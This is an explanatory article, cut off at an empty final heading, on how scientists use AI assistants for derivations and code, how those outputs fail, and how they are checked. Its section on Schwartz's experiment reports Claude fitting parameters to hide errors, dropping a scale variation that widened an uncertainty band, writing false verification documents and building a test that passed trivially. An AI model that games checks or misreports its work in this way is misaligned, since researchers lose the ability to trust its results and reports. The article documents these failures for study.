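# AI assistants in scientific research: disclosing their use, verifying their derivations and code, and the limits of machine-made algebra

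## How AI assistants are used to produce equations and code

In scientific research, an AI assistant is a large language model that a researcher uses to do part of the work, either alone or with tools such as a code interpreter, which runs programs. Much of that work is reading and editing, but researchers also ask assistants for the equations, proofs and lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger ones) that support a paper's claims, and for the code that produces its numbers. A printed equation looks the same whether a person worked it out over a week or a model wrote it in a minute, so readers need to know something about how such results are produced to judge how far to rely on them.

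A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of prose, mathematics and code, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic tests rate as good. The model writes its reply to a request one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything before it. Recent models also write out their working at length before they answer. This process does not require the model to look up a rule of algebra and apply it. A model integrates correctly because training has made the correct next line very probable, but sometimes a wrong line is more probable.

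A derivation is the chain of steps that leads from stated assumptions to an equation or theorem. Take a pendulum: a weight on a rigid, weightless rod of length L that swings without friction after someone lets it go from an angle θ₀. Conservation of energy gives the speed at every angle. Adding up the time that the weight spends at each angle gives the period, the time of one full swing, as an integral. That integral has no simple closed form, so physicists expand it in powers of the starting angle, measured in radians:

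T ≈ 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. Anyone who accepts the assumptions and every step must accept that the formula is correct, except for the small terms it omits. A single error, such as writing 1/3072 instead of 11/3072, produces a formula that looks just as plausible.

### Chat windows and agents

In a chat window, the researcher types a request, the model returns text, and the researcher copies the equation or script into a file and runs it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It writes a script, runs it, reads the error message, edits the file and tries again, often for hours. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes how tools such as the company's own Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can start from a research idea and a dataset, run an analysis, interpret the output and repeat the process.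 The distinction between chat and agents is becoming less clear because many chat products now run code too.

Researchers who copy code out of a chat window handle each piece at least once, while those who use an agent may not see every choice it makes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically decide what to do and the model mostly decides how to do it. In a research project, "how" can include a sign convention, the step size of an integration or the handling of missing data, and any of these can change a result. However, an agent can also check its own formula numerically and leave behind scripts and logs that let another person rerun the work.

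### One project, from question to draft

A research project starts with a question, and physicists disagree about whether humans will continue to be the ones who ask it. Chua (2026), in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, reports an exchange at an American Physical Society meeting where Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, called asking questions "100% our domain", at least so far. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard theorist on the same programme, was far more optimistic about AI, and both thought that it might learn to ask good questions within a decade. Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, later described a toolkit for exact calculations that he built with Anthropic's model Claude. Claude found links from his calculations to ecology and population genetics, but these were often correct and scientifically unremarkable until he brought in specialists. They steered Claude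 towards questions that researchers in their fields cared about.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to OpenAI's ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), scientists asked the model to propose a question in about 23% of the messages about research ideas, to refine an existing idea in 36%, and to help with a specific problem in 35%.

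The physicist can then ask an assistant to derive the whole expansion, or just one awkward integral in the middle. Mathematicians make similar requests. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes how ChatGPT constructed a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule) with special properties that Alonso Castillo-Ramirez needed for one component of a larger project. Another mathematician in the article pays $200 a month for Codex and uses it to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts.

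The physicist then tests the formula on numbers. For a release angle of 1 radian, the bracket in the pendulum formula comes to 1.0661. A direct numerical calculation of the swing gives 1.0663, and the omitted terms account for the difference. With the slipped coefficient the bracket comes to 1.0628, which is far enough off to reveal the error. At 0.1 radian, though, the slip changes only the seventh decimal place, so a physicist who tested only small swings would have accepted the wrong formula. Writing the test program is the sort of chore that people hand to an assistant. Abhijit Chakraborty, a postdoc at Virginia Tech, said in APS News' *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (2026) that a coding task of four or five hours can become a chatbot conversation of 10 to 15 minutes. But the assistant has then produced both the formula and its test, which raises the risk of correlated errors,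 meaning mistakes that several checkers tend to miss together, so that their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Finally, an assistant can turn notes into a manuscript with typeset equations. The physicist may post it as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, often on the server arXiv. The manuscript may include a disclosure statement, which lists the AI systems the authors used, what they used them for, and how they checked the output.

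Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, point out that a model can enter at nearly all of these stages, from the literature search to the symbolic derivation and the numerical experiment. They also insist on separate measures of AI-flavoured wording, disclosed use, substantive contribution to a proof or an analysis, and the correctness and worth of the result, which debate tends to lump together. These distinctions are useful well beyond statistics. If an assistant only smoothed the English of the clock paper, the physicist could discard its edits and keep the formula, but if it derived the formula, discarding its work would leave no paper. Counts of tell-tale vocabulary detect the first kind of help but rarely the second. Some requests are harder to classify, such as one to "tidy up" a proof, which sounds like copy-editing but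 may produce a version that drops a condition or hides a gap.

### Language models, computer algebra and proof assistants

Verification means any procedure that gives grounds for believing a result beyond the fact that a person or tool produced it. How much verification an output needs depends on the tool that produced it.

A language model's output is only as trustworthy as the checks applied to it, because right and wrong answers come in the same fluent prose. Early in 2026 the organizers of First Proof, a challenge that set models research-level problems in mathematics, had to sort through many confidently written submissions. "90 percent of the time it will come up with a solution," Williams, one of the organizers, complained in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Models have improved a great deal since, but a confident tone is still a poor guide to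 which answers are right.

A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica or SymPy, manipulates formulas by programmed rules. Its output is trustworthy to the extent that those rules are sound and the user has posed the right problem. For example, replacing √(x²) with x is correct only if x is not negative, which the user has to specify.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. This check is very reliable for the formal statement, but it cannot establish whether that statement is the one the author had in mind. The theorem and its proof must first be formalized, which means rewriting them in the program's language. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, compare the check to compiling a computer program and stress that it is the same whether a person or an AI system found the proof.

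A numerical certificate is enough for some claims. It is a computation that uses exact or rigorously bounded arithmetic to establish a finite claim, such as that the true pendulum factor at 1 radian lies between 1.0663 and 1.0664. An ordinary simulation gives the same digits but doesn't guarantee them, because nobody has bounded its rounding and step-size errors.

These tools are increasingly used together. An agent may write a SymPy script to expand an expression and Lean code to prove a lemma, then report that both succeeded. The evidence for the result is the script and the Lean file, which other people can rerun, rather than the agent's report, which is still text from a language model.

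### What models can do in late 2026

Language models now solve open problems, and proof assistants have checked much of that work. Krippendorf and colleagues give two examples. OpenAI released a proof and a Lean formalization showing that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved but no one had fully checked with a proof assistant. That formalization built in part on a community project led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

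AI assistants can now also handle very large amounts of algebra. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, publicly challenged AI companies with a problem from his old subfield that had a known method but was hard because of the amount of computation. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) recounts that Claude had solved it a month later. The result was a nine-loop amplitude in a simplified theory of particle interactions. An amplitude determines how likely a given collision outcome is, and each further loop adds a finer correction that usually takes much longer to compute.

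AI models can do algebra, but deciding which of their outputs to trust, and on what grounds, is much harder, because the appendix of a routine paper doesn't get the scrutiny that a famous theorem does. Krippendorf and colleagues note that an expert may need days to check an argument that takes minutes to generate.

### How many researchers use AI, and for what

Researchers' use of AI has spread fast. In June 2024, 25.9% of 6,215 researchers at Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies used AI tools at least daily and 22.2% never used them, according to the Max Planck Society's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025). Two years later, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google-led study, reported that nearly half of more than 600 scientists used AI daily. The samples differ too much to measure a trend, but it is hard to doubt that use has grown. In Russia,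 85% of about 1,200 scientists surveyed by the Higher School of Economics used AI, according to Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026). In a worldwide survey by Springer Nature and Fudan University with over 10,400 responses, about 48% of early-career researchers regularly used AI to gather information or edit papers, compared with about 34% of their seniors, according to 冯's *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现* (2026).

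Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had used AI in research, but only 20% regularly used a coding agent. That share was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. Generating code was the most common use of AI, reported by 97% of the agent users and 77% of the other AI users, while only a third of all AI users had drafted prose with it. Anthropic recruited participants by offering access to paid Claude accounts, so the true rates among social scientists are probably lower. Physics Today reports that code was also the most common use among recent physics graduates in the United States, and that those with doctorates were more likely than those with bachelor's degrees to use AI on complex mathematical problems or equations.

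Usage logs give a different ranking. Reading made up 28% and writing 27% of the average scientist's research messages in the OpenAI study. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) sorted 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 and found that data analysis was the most common use, at 33.7% of sessions in the general Claude products and 48.1% in Claude Code. Some of the disagreement comes from what each figure counts. OpenAI reports that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, whereas EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) puts ideas and hypotheses at 4.2% of Claude sessions. Both can be true, since a scientist who sends three such messages during the study counts fully towards the 68%.

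The logs also have weaknesses, since both companies studied their own customers and used a model to classify the data. Anthropic's classifier identified the right field for 83% of 5,000 synthetic transcripts with known labels and the right task for 69%, according to a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. In the same summary, mathematics, statistics and computer science make up a larger share of Claude use than of the world's researchers. That is suggestive, but none of the headline categories isolates derivations, and these figures don't show how many published equations a model derived.

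There is also little data on how often scientists check AI output. Scientists in the OpenAI study followed up on the model's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task called for expertise. This figure may understate checking, since chat logs don't record work done on paper, or overstate it, since the follow-ups include requests for clarification and revision. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that about 45% of the 251 participants OpenAI surveyed said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited the tool's value. The same participants estimated that research coding would take nearly three times as long without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such estimates because he thinks people are poor judges of their own productivity, especially if they are enthusiastic about AI.

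All these figures concern where results come from. Whether anyone checked a result and who is responsible if it is wrong are separate questions. In the clock paper, a model may have derived the formula and a student tested it at a dozen angles, large and small, or a professor may have derived it by hand and nobody checked it. The formula would be more credible in the first case, but neither case settles who would write the correction if a reader found the coefficient wrong.

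## How a language model's derivation goes wrong

### From prompt to derivation

An assistant writes a derivation as it writes any other text, one fragment, or token, at a time. The software picks each token from those to which the model assigns a high probability. A mistake in an early line therefore influences every later one. When the model reaches the coefficient of θ₀⁴ in the pendulum formula, it may have derived 11/3072 in the preceding lines. But the finished formula may also have appeared so often in its training data that the right digits are probable whatever those lines contain.

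Intermediate working makes a language model's derivation much more reliable, because each line has to bridge only a small gap and the model can test a formula on a special case, find a mismatch and start again. An assistant can call a computer algebra system, which does the calculation and adds the result to the text, but the model still determines which expression to send and how to use the answer. A model can also revise its work after feedback, such as an error message, a plot that disagrees with a simulation or a complaint from the physicist. The risk is that it may make a curve agree with the simulation by adjusting a parameter until the mismatch disappears, instead of finding the error in the formula.

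The longer a derivation is, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, the whole derivation is right only about 61% of the time.

A fluent step need not be a calculated one, and sometimes the text itself proves it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, gave 39 models 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. One problem asked for the central charge c of a certain system, a number that depends on a parameter λ. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an expression for c/2 that simplifies to

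λ² + (λ − 1)² − 2λ(λ − 1) = (λ − (λ − 1))² = 1

This would make c equal to 2 for every λ. The response then mentioned "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gave c = −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which is correct but does not follow from the steps shown.

Liu and colleagues call a response unfaithful if its final answer is right but its derivation doesn't justify it. On average, 7.2% of a model's correct answers were unfaithful. The rate was roughly 20–40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. These figures are rough, because another model judged the responses and agreed with human experts on only 73% of a sample of 60. An unfaithful answer also didn't necessarily come from memory, since the model may have done the missing calculation in working that the response doesn't show. But recall is the most likely explanation for a textbook quantity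 like the central charge.

### Schwartz's experiment

Research problems often have no published answer for a model to recall, and it may use a formula from a neighbouring problem instead. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), an essay on Anthropic's website, documents one such case in unusual detail. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics. He gave it only text prompts, edited no files and pasted in none of his own calculations, but allowed himself to paste in output from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Asking for the whole paper in a single prompt had failed with every leading model. He chose a project suited to a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could do himself, so that he could check every step.

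The calculation concerns the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. The C-parameter describes the shape of that debris with a number between 0, for two back-to-back sprays, and 1, for debris that flies out evenly in all directions. Three particles can reach at most C = 3/4, when they share the energy equally and fly apart at angles of 120°, so higher values require a fourth particle. Just above C = 3/4, a boundary called a Sudakov shoulder, the usual approximation contains logarithms that grow without limit. The aim was to add up the most important of these logarithms to all orders, a procedure called resummation.

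Schwartz had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each draft a plan, and merged the results into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude kept a separate summary file for each task to look up earlier results. Its first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours. It declared the first stage finished after completing 7 of its 14 tasks. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, and its theoretical curves agreed with a simulation.

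When Schwartz read the draft, he asked Claude to confirm that it included the results from the task files, and Claude reported an incorrect formula. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". It had adjusted parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch. Most of the mistakes were minor. Fixing them took a couple more days, after which further requests to look for errors found none.

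There were still serious errors, including one in a plot with an uncertainty band. Physicists obtain such a band by varying the energy scales in a calculation and seeing how far the prediction moves. Schwartz had asked for three variations, but Claude left one out because it made the band too wide, and then altered the curve to look smoother. Schwartz says that the plot was too good, but he doesn't say which check exposed the problem or how long it took to find. He concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

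The worst error was in the factorization formula, on which all the later results depended. Such a formula splits a prediction into functions that physicists can calculate one at a time. This one has a function for the initial collision, one for each of three jets (narrow sprays of particles) and one for low-energy (soft) radiation. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he took hours to establish that it was the problem. He fixed it with one prompt, which told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. According to the finished paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), the standard jet function measures the total mass of a jet, while the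 new one adds up the squares of the particles' momenta perpendicular to the plane of the three jets, each divided by the particle's energy.

The treatment of soft radiation contained a related mistake. The draft asserted, without a derivation, that a soft particle of energy ω raises C by an amount proportional to ω/Q, where Q is the total energy. Schwartz thought that the set-up seemed off and told Claude to start again from scratch. Claude then found the two lines that made the assertion and derived a quadratic dependence instead. He doesn't say how long this took, but the definition of C makes the point in a few lines. C depends on three numbers that add up to 1 and measure how the momentum spreads along three perpendicular directions:

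C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

For three equal particles in a plane, the numbers are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so C = 3/4. A soft particle with momentum kₓ out of the plane raises the third number from 0 to about kₓ²/(ωQ) and lowers the other two slightly. To first order, this gives

C ≈ 3/4 + (3/2) kₓ²/(ωQ)

A soft particle that stays in the plane therefore adds nothing at this order. The asserted rule gives a reasonable size for the contribution of a particle that moves well out of the plane, but it ignores the particle's direction, which the integral over soft radiation depends on.

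Schwartz also asked Claude to check that its formulas reproduced the known lower-order results. Claude repeatedly produced "verification" documents with plausible reasons for coefficients that were not in the paper. Schwartz found this by challenging the documents, and again doesn't say how long this took. Separately, Claude simplified a formula in the code by following patterns from other examples, and acknowledged only after hours of debugging that its test held trivially.

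Getting the results right took about a week. Schwartz had to name the standard checks in his field one by one, and each exposed errors, although Claude took only about five minutes to do each check. The project went through more than 110 drafts and used 36 million tokens and over 40 hours of computing on his own machine. It took two weeks, and he estimated that it would have taken three to five months without AI.

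A few slips survived all this. The version of the paper dated 7 January 2026 also writes C as 3/2 times a sum in which each pair of particles counts once. For three equal momenta at 120° this gives 3/8, half the correct value, so the factor should be 3. Shortly afterwards the paper sets out to maximize this fraction:

C = 6s₁₂s₁₃s₂₃ / [(1 − s₁₂)(1 − s₁₃)(1 − s₂₃)]

The three variables are positive and add up to 1. The printed calculation maximizes only the numerator, which doesn't show where the whole fraction is largest. The stated maximum of 3/4 is still correct. Since 1 − s₁₂ = s₁₃ + s₂₃ ≥ 2√(s₁₃s₂₃), and likewise for the other two brackets, the denominator is at least 8s₁₂s₁₃s₂₃, and C is at most 6/8. Neither slip affects the shoulder's position, because the three-particle formula is right. But both are in the most elementary part of the paper, where anyone can check them by hand.

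### Kinds of error, and whether they show on the page

Sign and factor errors are the most familiar kind and the easiest to find. In one of the problems set by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna had to count the lines in a Feynman diagram, a drawing that stands for a term in a calculation. An internal line has two ends and an external line has one, so a diagram with I internal lines and E external lines has 2I + E line ends. The model wrote I + E, and its final formula was wrong. Anyone who redoes that step can spot the error. Other errors of this kind take more knowledge to find. GPT-5.6 Terra got twice the correct value for a squared mass because it didn't account for a field's unusual normalization, and a reader who didn't check the normalization would see nothing wrong with the step.

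Drift between conventions is harder to see, because every line may be correct under some convention. Physicists differ over signs, units and factors of 2π, but a paper has to keep to one choice. Schwartz found that Claude kept returning to textbook defaults even after he made it write down the paper's conventions. In the Liu study, Moonshot's Kimi K3 derived the charge that a problem asked for, then multiplied it by e to get the more familiar form, which was wrong under the definitions given. Replacing the right result with a familiar one accounted for about 23% of failures among the stronger half of the models and 13% among the rest. To catch such an error, a reader has to compare the formula with definitions that may be many pages away.

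A language model sometimes takes a formula that is correct in one setting and uses it in another where it doesn't hold. The factorization formula is one example. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, reports another, in which three of four attempts at a problem used a minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity. Such errors are hard to spot because the formula looks familiar and the algebra that follows can be flawless. To catch one, a reader has to know the formula's original setting or derive the formula again.

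When a model asserts a step without deriving it, a reader can sometimes see the gap. Schwartz eventually banned phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" from Claude's work because Claude used them in place of calculations. But human authors skip steps too, so a gap is worth checking but doesn't prove there is an error. A missing case is harder to notice, because every line of a derivation can be correct even when the omission leaves its conclusion unproven. On one problem in the audit, all four attempts treated a system as superconducting and left out a limit, allowed by the question, in which electrons cannot move between sites.

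Besides making errors in a derivation, a model may falsely report having checked it. If a manuscript states that its formula agrees with the known lower-order result, readers cannot tell from that sentence whether the comparison took place. Schwartz lists such false reports among Claude's main weaknesses, and adds that under pressure it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want. Only the calculation itself can expose a false report, and papers often omit it. Even when a model does perform the calculation, it may not test the result. In the coding episode, Claude had multiplied the expected result by a factor and then set the factor to 1, which guaranteed agreement.

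### How accurate models are now

Opus 4.5's successors make far fewer mistakes on problems with known answers. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 85.3% of the 75 problems. Opus 5.5, released in September, solved 98.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved all of them. The problems range from advanced graduate exercises to early research questions, and each has a single closed-form answer. A computer algebra system confirmed only 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers as equivalent to the reference, and Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, accepted the rest. Claude Opus 5 agreed with human experts on correctness in 98% of the sampled responses, so the scores are probably close to right. However, the tests score only the answers, so a model can get full marks with an invalid derivation.

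Low scores on older tests are also suspect. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors and attributed only 19 to the models. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong reference solutions or graders that rejected correct answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, was 32.3%, but the model scored 87.5% on the 54 challenges retained in the audit. The two figures cover different sets of questions, but most of the gap remained when the experts regraded answers to the original wording. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the corrected score was 78.7% for a single attempt. At least one of four attempts was correct on 91.4% of the questions, but a researcher with four conflicting derivations still has to work out which one is right.

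Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, gave models a more demanding test. They took 63 problems from published theoretical physics papers, most with four or five parts, and had the models derive the results without tools or access to the papers. A problem counted as solved only if every part was correct.

| Model | Average share of parts correct | Whole problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.3% | 68.3% |
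| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 86.9% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.3% | 52.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.7% | 49.2% |

Of the 133 incomplete solutions, 78 failed on a single part. One wrong normalization may make a paper's main result wrong, even though a student who missed one part of a homework problem would still get a good mark. The models failed in different ways. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 31 wrong parts, 20 were incomplete or unsupported, often because the model stated a result without the derivation the problem asked for. Of GLM-5.2's 47 wrong parts, 29 were calculation errors.

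Zhang and colleagues also wrote 43 problems that require a model to work out the consequences of changing an assumption in a published paper. These are closer to research, because the model has to recognize which of the original arguments still hold. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 74.4% of them completely without tools and 79.1% with tools for symbolic computation and literature searches. Qwen3.7-Max solved 18.6% without tools and 39.5% with them. Across the problems that models answered in both settings, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with tools, but conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. The settings also differed in how much reasoning the models could do, so tools may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a computer algebra system can correct a coefficient but cannot detect that a model started from the wrong equation.

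Older models show the same weakness. *PRL-Bench* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) classified models' errors on problems from recent physics papers. For most models, roughly 45–55% of errors came from using an inappropriate theory or formula; for GPT-5.4 the figure was 47%. Calculation errors made up about 20–30%. The Yale-led audit didn't cover this benchmark, so some of those errors may be grading mistakes.

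### Reports from experts

Research, unlike a benchmark, often doesn't supply a well-posed question. In May 2026 the theoretical physicist Jacques Distler wrote on his blog that Claude Opus 4.7 had only moderately impressed him in physics. His project with Andreas Karch required many Feynman diagrams in a three-dimensional theory, and Karch had tried to have Claude compute them. Software packages have done such calculations for decades, but Distler (2026), in *Code*, called Claude's results "nothing short of hopeless" and decided to do the work himself. In March, Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, had similarly reported that a colleague found the tools much less effective on little-explored problems in higher dimensions than on familiar ones.

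Language models have also had striking successes. Anthropic's roundup *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a preprint in which GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for a quantity describing certain collisions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. Physicists had long assumed that the quantity was zero. In mathematics, an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was then an open problem about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. According to Anthropic, the attempt still raised the proven share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Physics may be harder for these systems. When Ansari and colleagues applied AI agents to several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents made much less progress than similar systems had made in mathematics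 and fully solved none.

The nine-loop amplitude shows how far a model can now get with an established method. In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), the August post that set the challenge, von Hippel dismissed earlier AI results in the field as student-level and expected nine loops to take either enormous computing power or a new idea. In a follow-up, *It Got to My Field*, he writes that Claude needed neither. Claude followed a recipe that physicists had refined over several papers. The work used a publicly available model and cost about $1,000, at least 90% of which went to the language model. Anthropic paid von Hippel to write about the result on its site, and he had not seen the logs, but he found the account credible. Another group got most of the same result around the same time with much less help from AI.

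Karch's diagrams and Anthropic's nine-loop problem both had known methods, so other differences may explain why the results differed. Distler doesn't give the prompts, the tools or the version of Claude that Karch used. The version may matter, since von Hippel doubts that Anthropic could have managed nine loops six months earlier. Anthropic also chose its problem from several in von Hippel's post, and he notes that it happened to be particularly easy to verify. Distler's own experience also suggests that ease of verification matters. He found Claude excellent at updating software that came with extensive tests, but saw it go badly wrong where there were none.

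## Using one model to check another

A researcher who doesn't have time to check every line of a derivation can use another model to check it. In a procedure called generate-and-verify, one model instance (a separate session without access to the others' conversations) proposes a result and other instances review it. The first instance revises its work, and the loop repeats until the reviewing instances report no more problems. The instances can be copies of one model or models from different companies.

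### What the loop gains

Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, argues in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that using separate generators and verifiers produces more reliable results than relying on a single answer. He used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Max in this way, and according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final checks. His verifier prompt, only a few lines long, told the model that it was a world-class theoretical physicist and asked it to review each equation and step and list every problem.

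Hsu said on his podcast, Manifold, in December 2025 that the loop suppresses both calculation errors and a more serious kind of mistake, in which a model proposes a plausible technique from a field the researcher doesn't know. In his own project, the models suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, which derives its results from a short list of explicit assumptions. The verifiers' assessments never converged, with some calling the idea fruitful and others calling it wrong. Hsu had to learn the field before he could conclude that the idea failed, because the theories in his project probably violate those assumptions. He now treats a lack of convergence as a strong sign that a result is wrong, and convergence as a somewhat weaker sign that it is right.

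Hsu's evidence is his own experience rather than measured error rates, and the models' agreement is sometimes hard to interpret. In one calculation, he judged that GPT-5 was right and that Gemini and Qwen-Max were at first wrong. After several rounds of verification all three agreed, and Hsu checked the result himself. But a model that changes its answer after reading another model's argument may have corrected a mistake or may have just adopted the other model's answer. The agreement would have been better evidence if the models had reached the same answer separately.

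### A paper whose main idea came from GPT-5

The project began as a test of whether models understood a 2014 paper by Hsu on nonlinear quantum mechanics. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation is linear, so the sum of two solutions is also a solution. The Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how a system changes over time, doesn't depend on the system's state. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear versions in which it does. GPT-5 summarized Hsu's paper well, then offered to rework the problem in the Tomonaga–Schwinger formulation of quantum field theory. Hsu accepted, and within seconds GPT-5 produced the central equation of his *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), published in Physics Letters B. Hsu believes this was the first published article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI model. The paper's acknowledgements,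 however, mention the models mainly for checking results, formatting and exploring related work.

The equation is a test of whether a theory is compatible with relativity. Observers who move at different speeds disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so they cut spacetime into different slices, each of which represents one moment. A theory's predictions must not depend on the slicing. Take two points x and y that are too far apart for light to connect them. Pushing the slice forward slightly at x and then at y must lead to the same state as doing so in the opposite order. In a linear theory, this requires the Hamiltonian densities at the two points to commute, meaning that H(x)H(y) − H(y)H(x), written [H(x), H(y)], is zero. With a state-dependent term N added to the Hamiltonian density, the condition becomes

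[H(x), N_y] + [N_x, H(y)] + [N_x, N_y] + iħ(δ_yN_x − δ_xN_y) = 0

The three brackets measure whether the operators at x and y commute. The last part measures whether a push at one point alters N at the other, which can happen because the push changes the state.

Hsu applied the criterion to three kinds of nonlinear term. Weinberg's term multiplies an operator at x by its own average value at x, and it passes as long as distant operators still commute. A term that uses averages at other places fails, and so does a more recent proposal by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, which uses averages only from points in the past that could have influenced x. Hsu then argued that even Weinberg's term may fail, because distant operators are not guaranteed to keep commuting when the evolution depends on the state.

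### Local or linear?

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, replied in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the criterion tests for a different property. He compared Hsu's three nonlinear Hamiltonians with linear counterparts. A Hamiltonian is local if each of its terms involves a single point, and nonlocal if it has terms that link different points.

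| | Local Hamiltonian | Nonlocal Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear theory | Passes, if distant operators commute | Fails |

Making a theory nonlocal changes the outcome, but making it nonlinear does not. Yet Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed around 1990 that nonlinear theories conflict with relativity even when their Hamiltonians are local.

Oppenheim illustrates their argument with two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, who each hold one particle of a pair in a singlet state:

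(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2

Here the first arrow is Alice's spin and the second is Bob's. If both measure spin along the same axis, they always get opposite results. Let Z be the operator for Bob's vertical spin, with value +1 for up and −1 for down. Suppose Bob's Hamiltonian is a term of Weinberg's type, λ⟨Z⟩Z, where ⟨Z⟩ is the average value of Z and λ is a constant. Up and down are equally likely at first, so ⟨Z⟩ = ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0 and Bob's Hamiltonian is zero. Now Alice measures her particle and finds it up. This projects the pair onto |↑↓⟩, so Bob's particle is down, ⟨Z⟩ = −1 and his Hamiltonian is −λZ. Alice's measurement has therefore changed the Hamiltonian of Bob's particle, which may be light years away.

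Bob can't detect this change, because a spin that points straight down stays down under either Hamiltonian. But if Alice measures along an axis tilted at 45° to the vertical, her two possible results leave Bob's spin pointing in opposite directions along that axis. The nonlinear term then rotates his spin about the vertical, in opposite senses for the two results. Over many pairs, Bob's average spin in the horizontal direction at right angles to Alice's axis drifts away from zero. It would have stayed at zero if she had done nothing, so she can send him a signal faster than light.

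GPT-5's criterion can't detect this problem, because it compares different ways of slicing the evolution and includes no measurement on one half of an entangled pair. The algebra may still be correct. A verifier that checks each equation and each step can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that it answers the question in the paper's title. The way to find that out is to try the criterion on cases with known answers. It gave the same results after Oppenheim had removed the nonlinearity, so it couldn't be a test for nonlinearity.

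Oppenheim also missed this at first. When he wrote the first version of his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he had no reason to doubt the mathematics and complained mainly that physicists had known the answer for 35 years. He added the more serious objection after a closer look.

### How Hsu and other physicists responded

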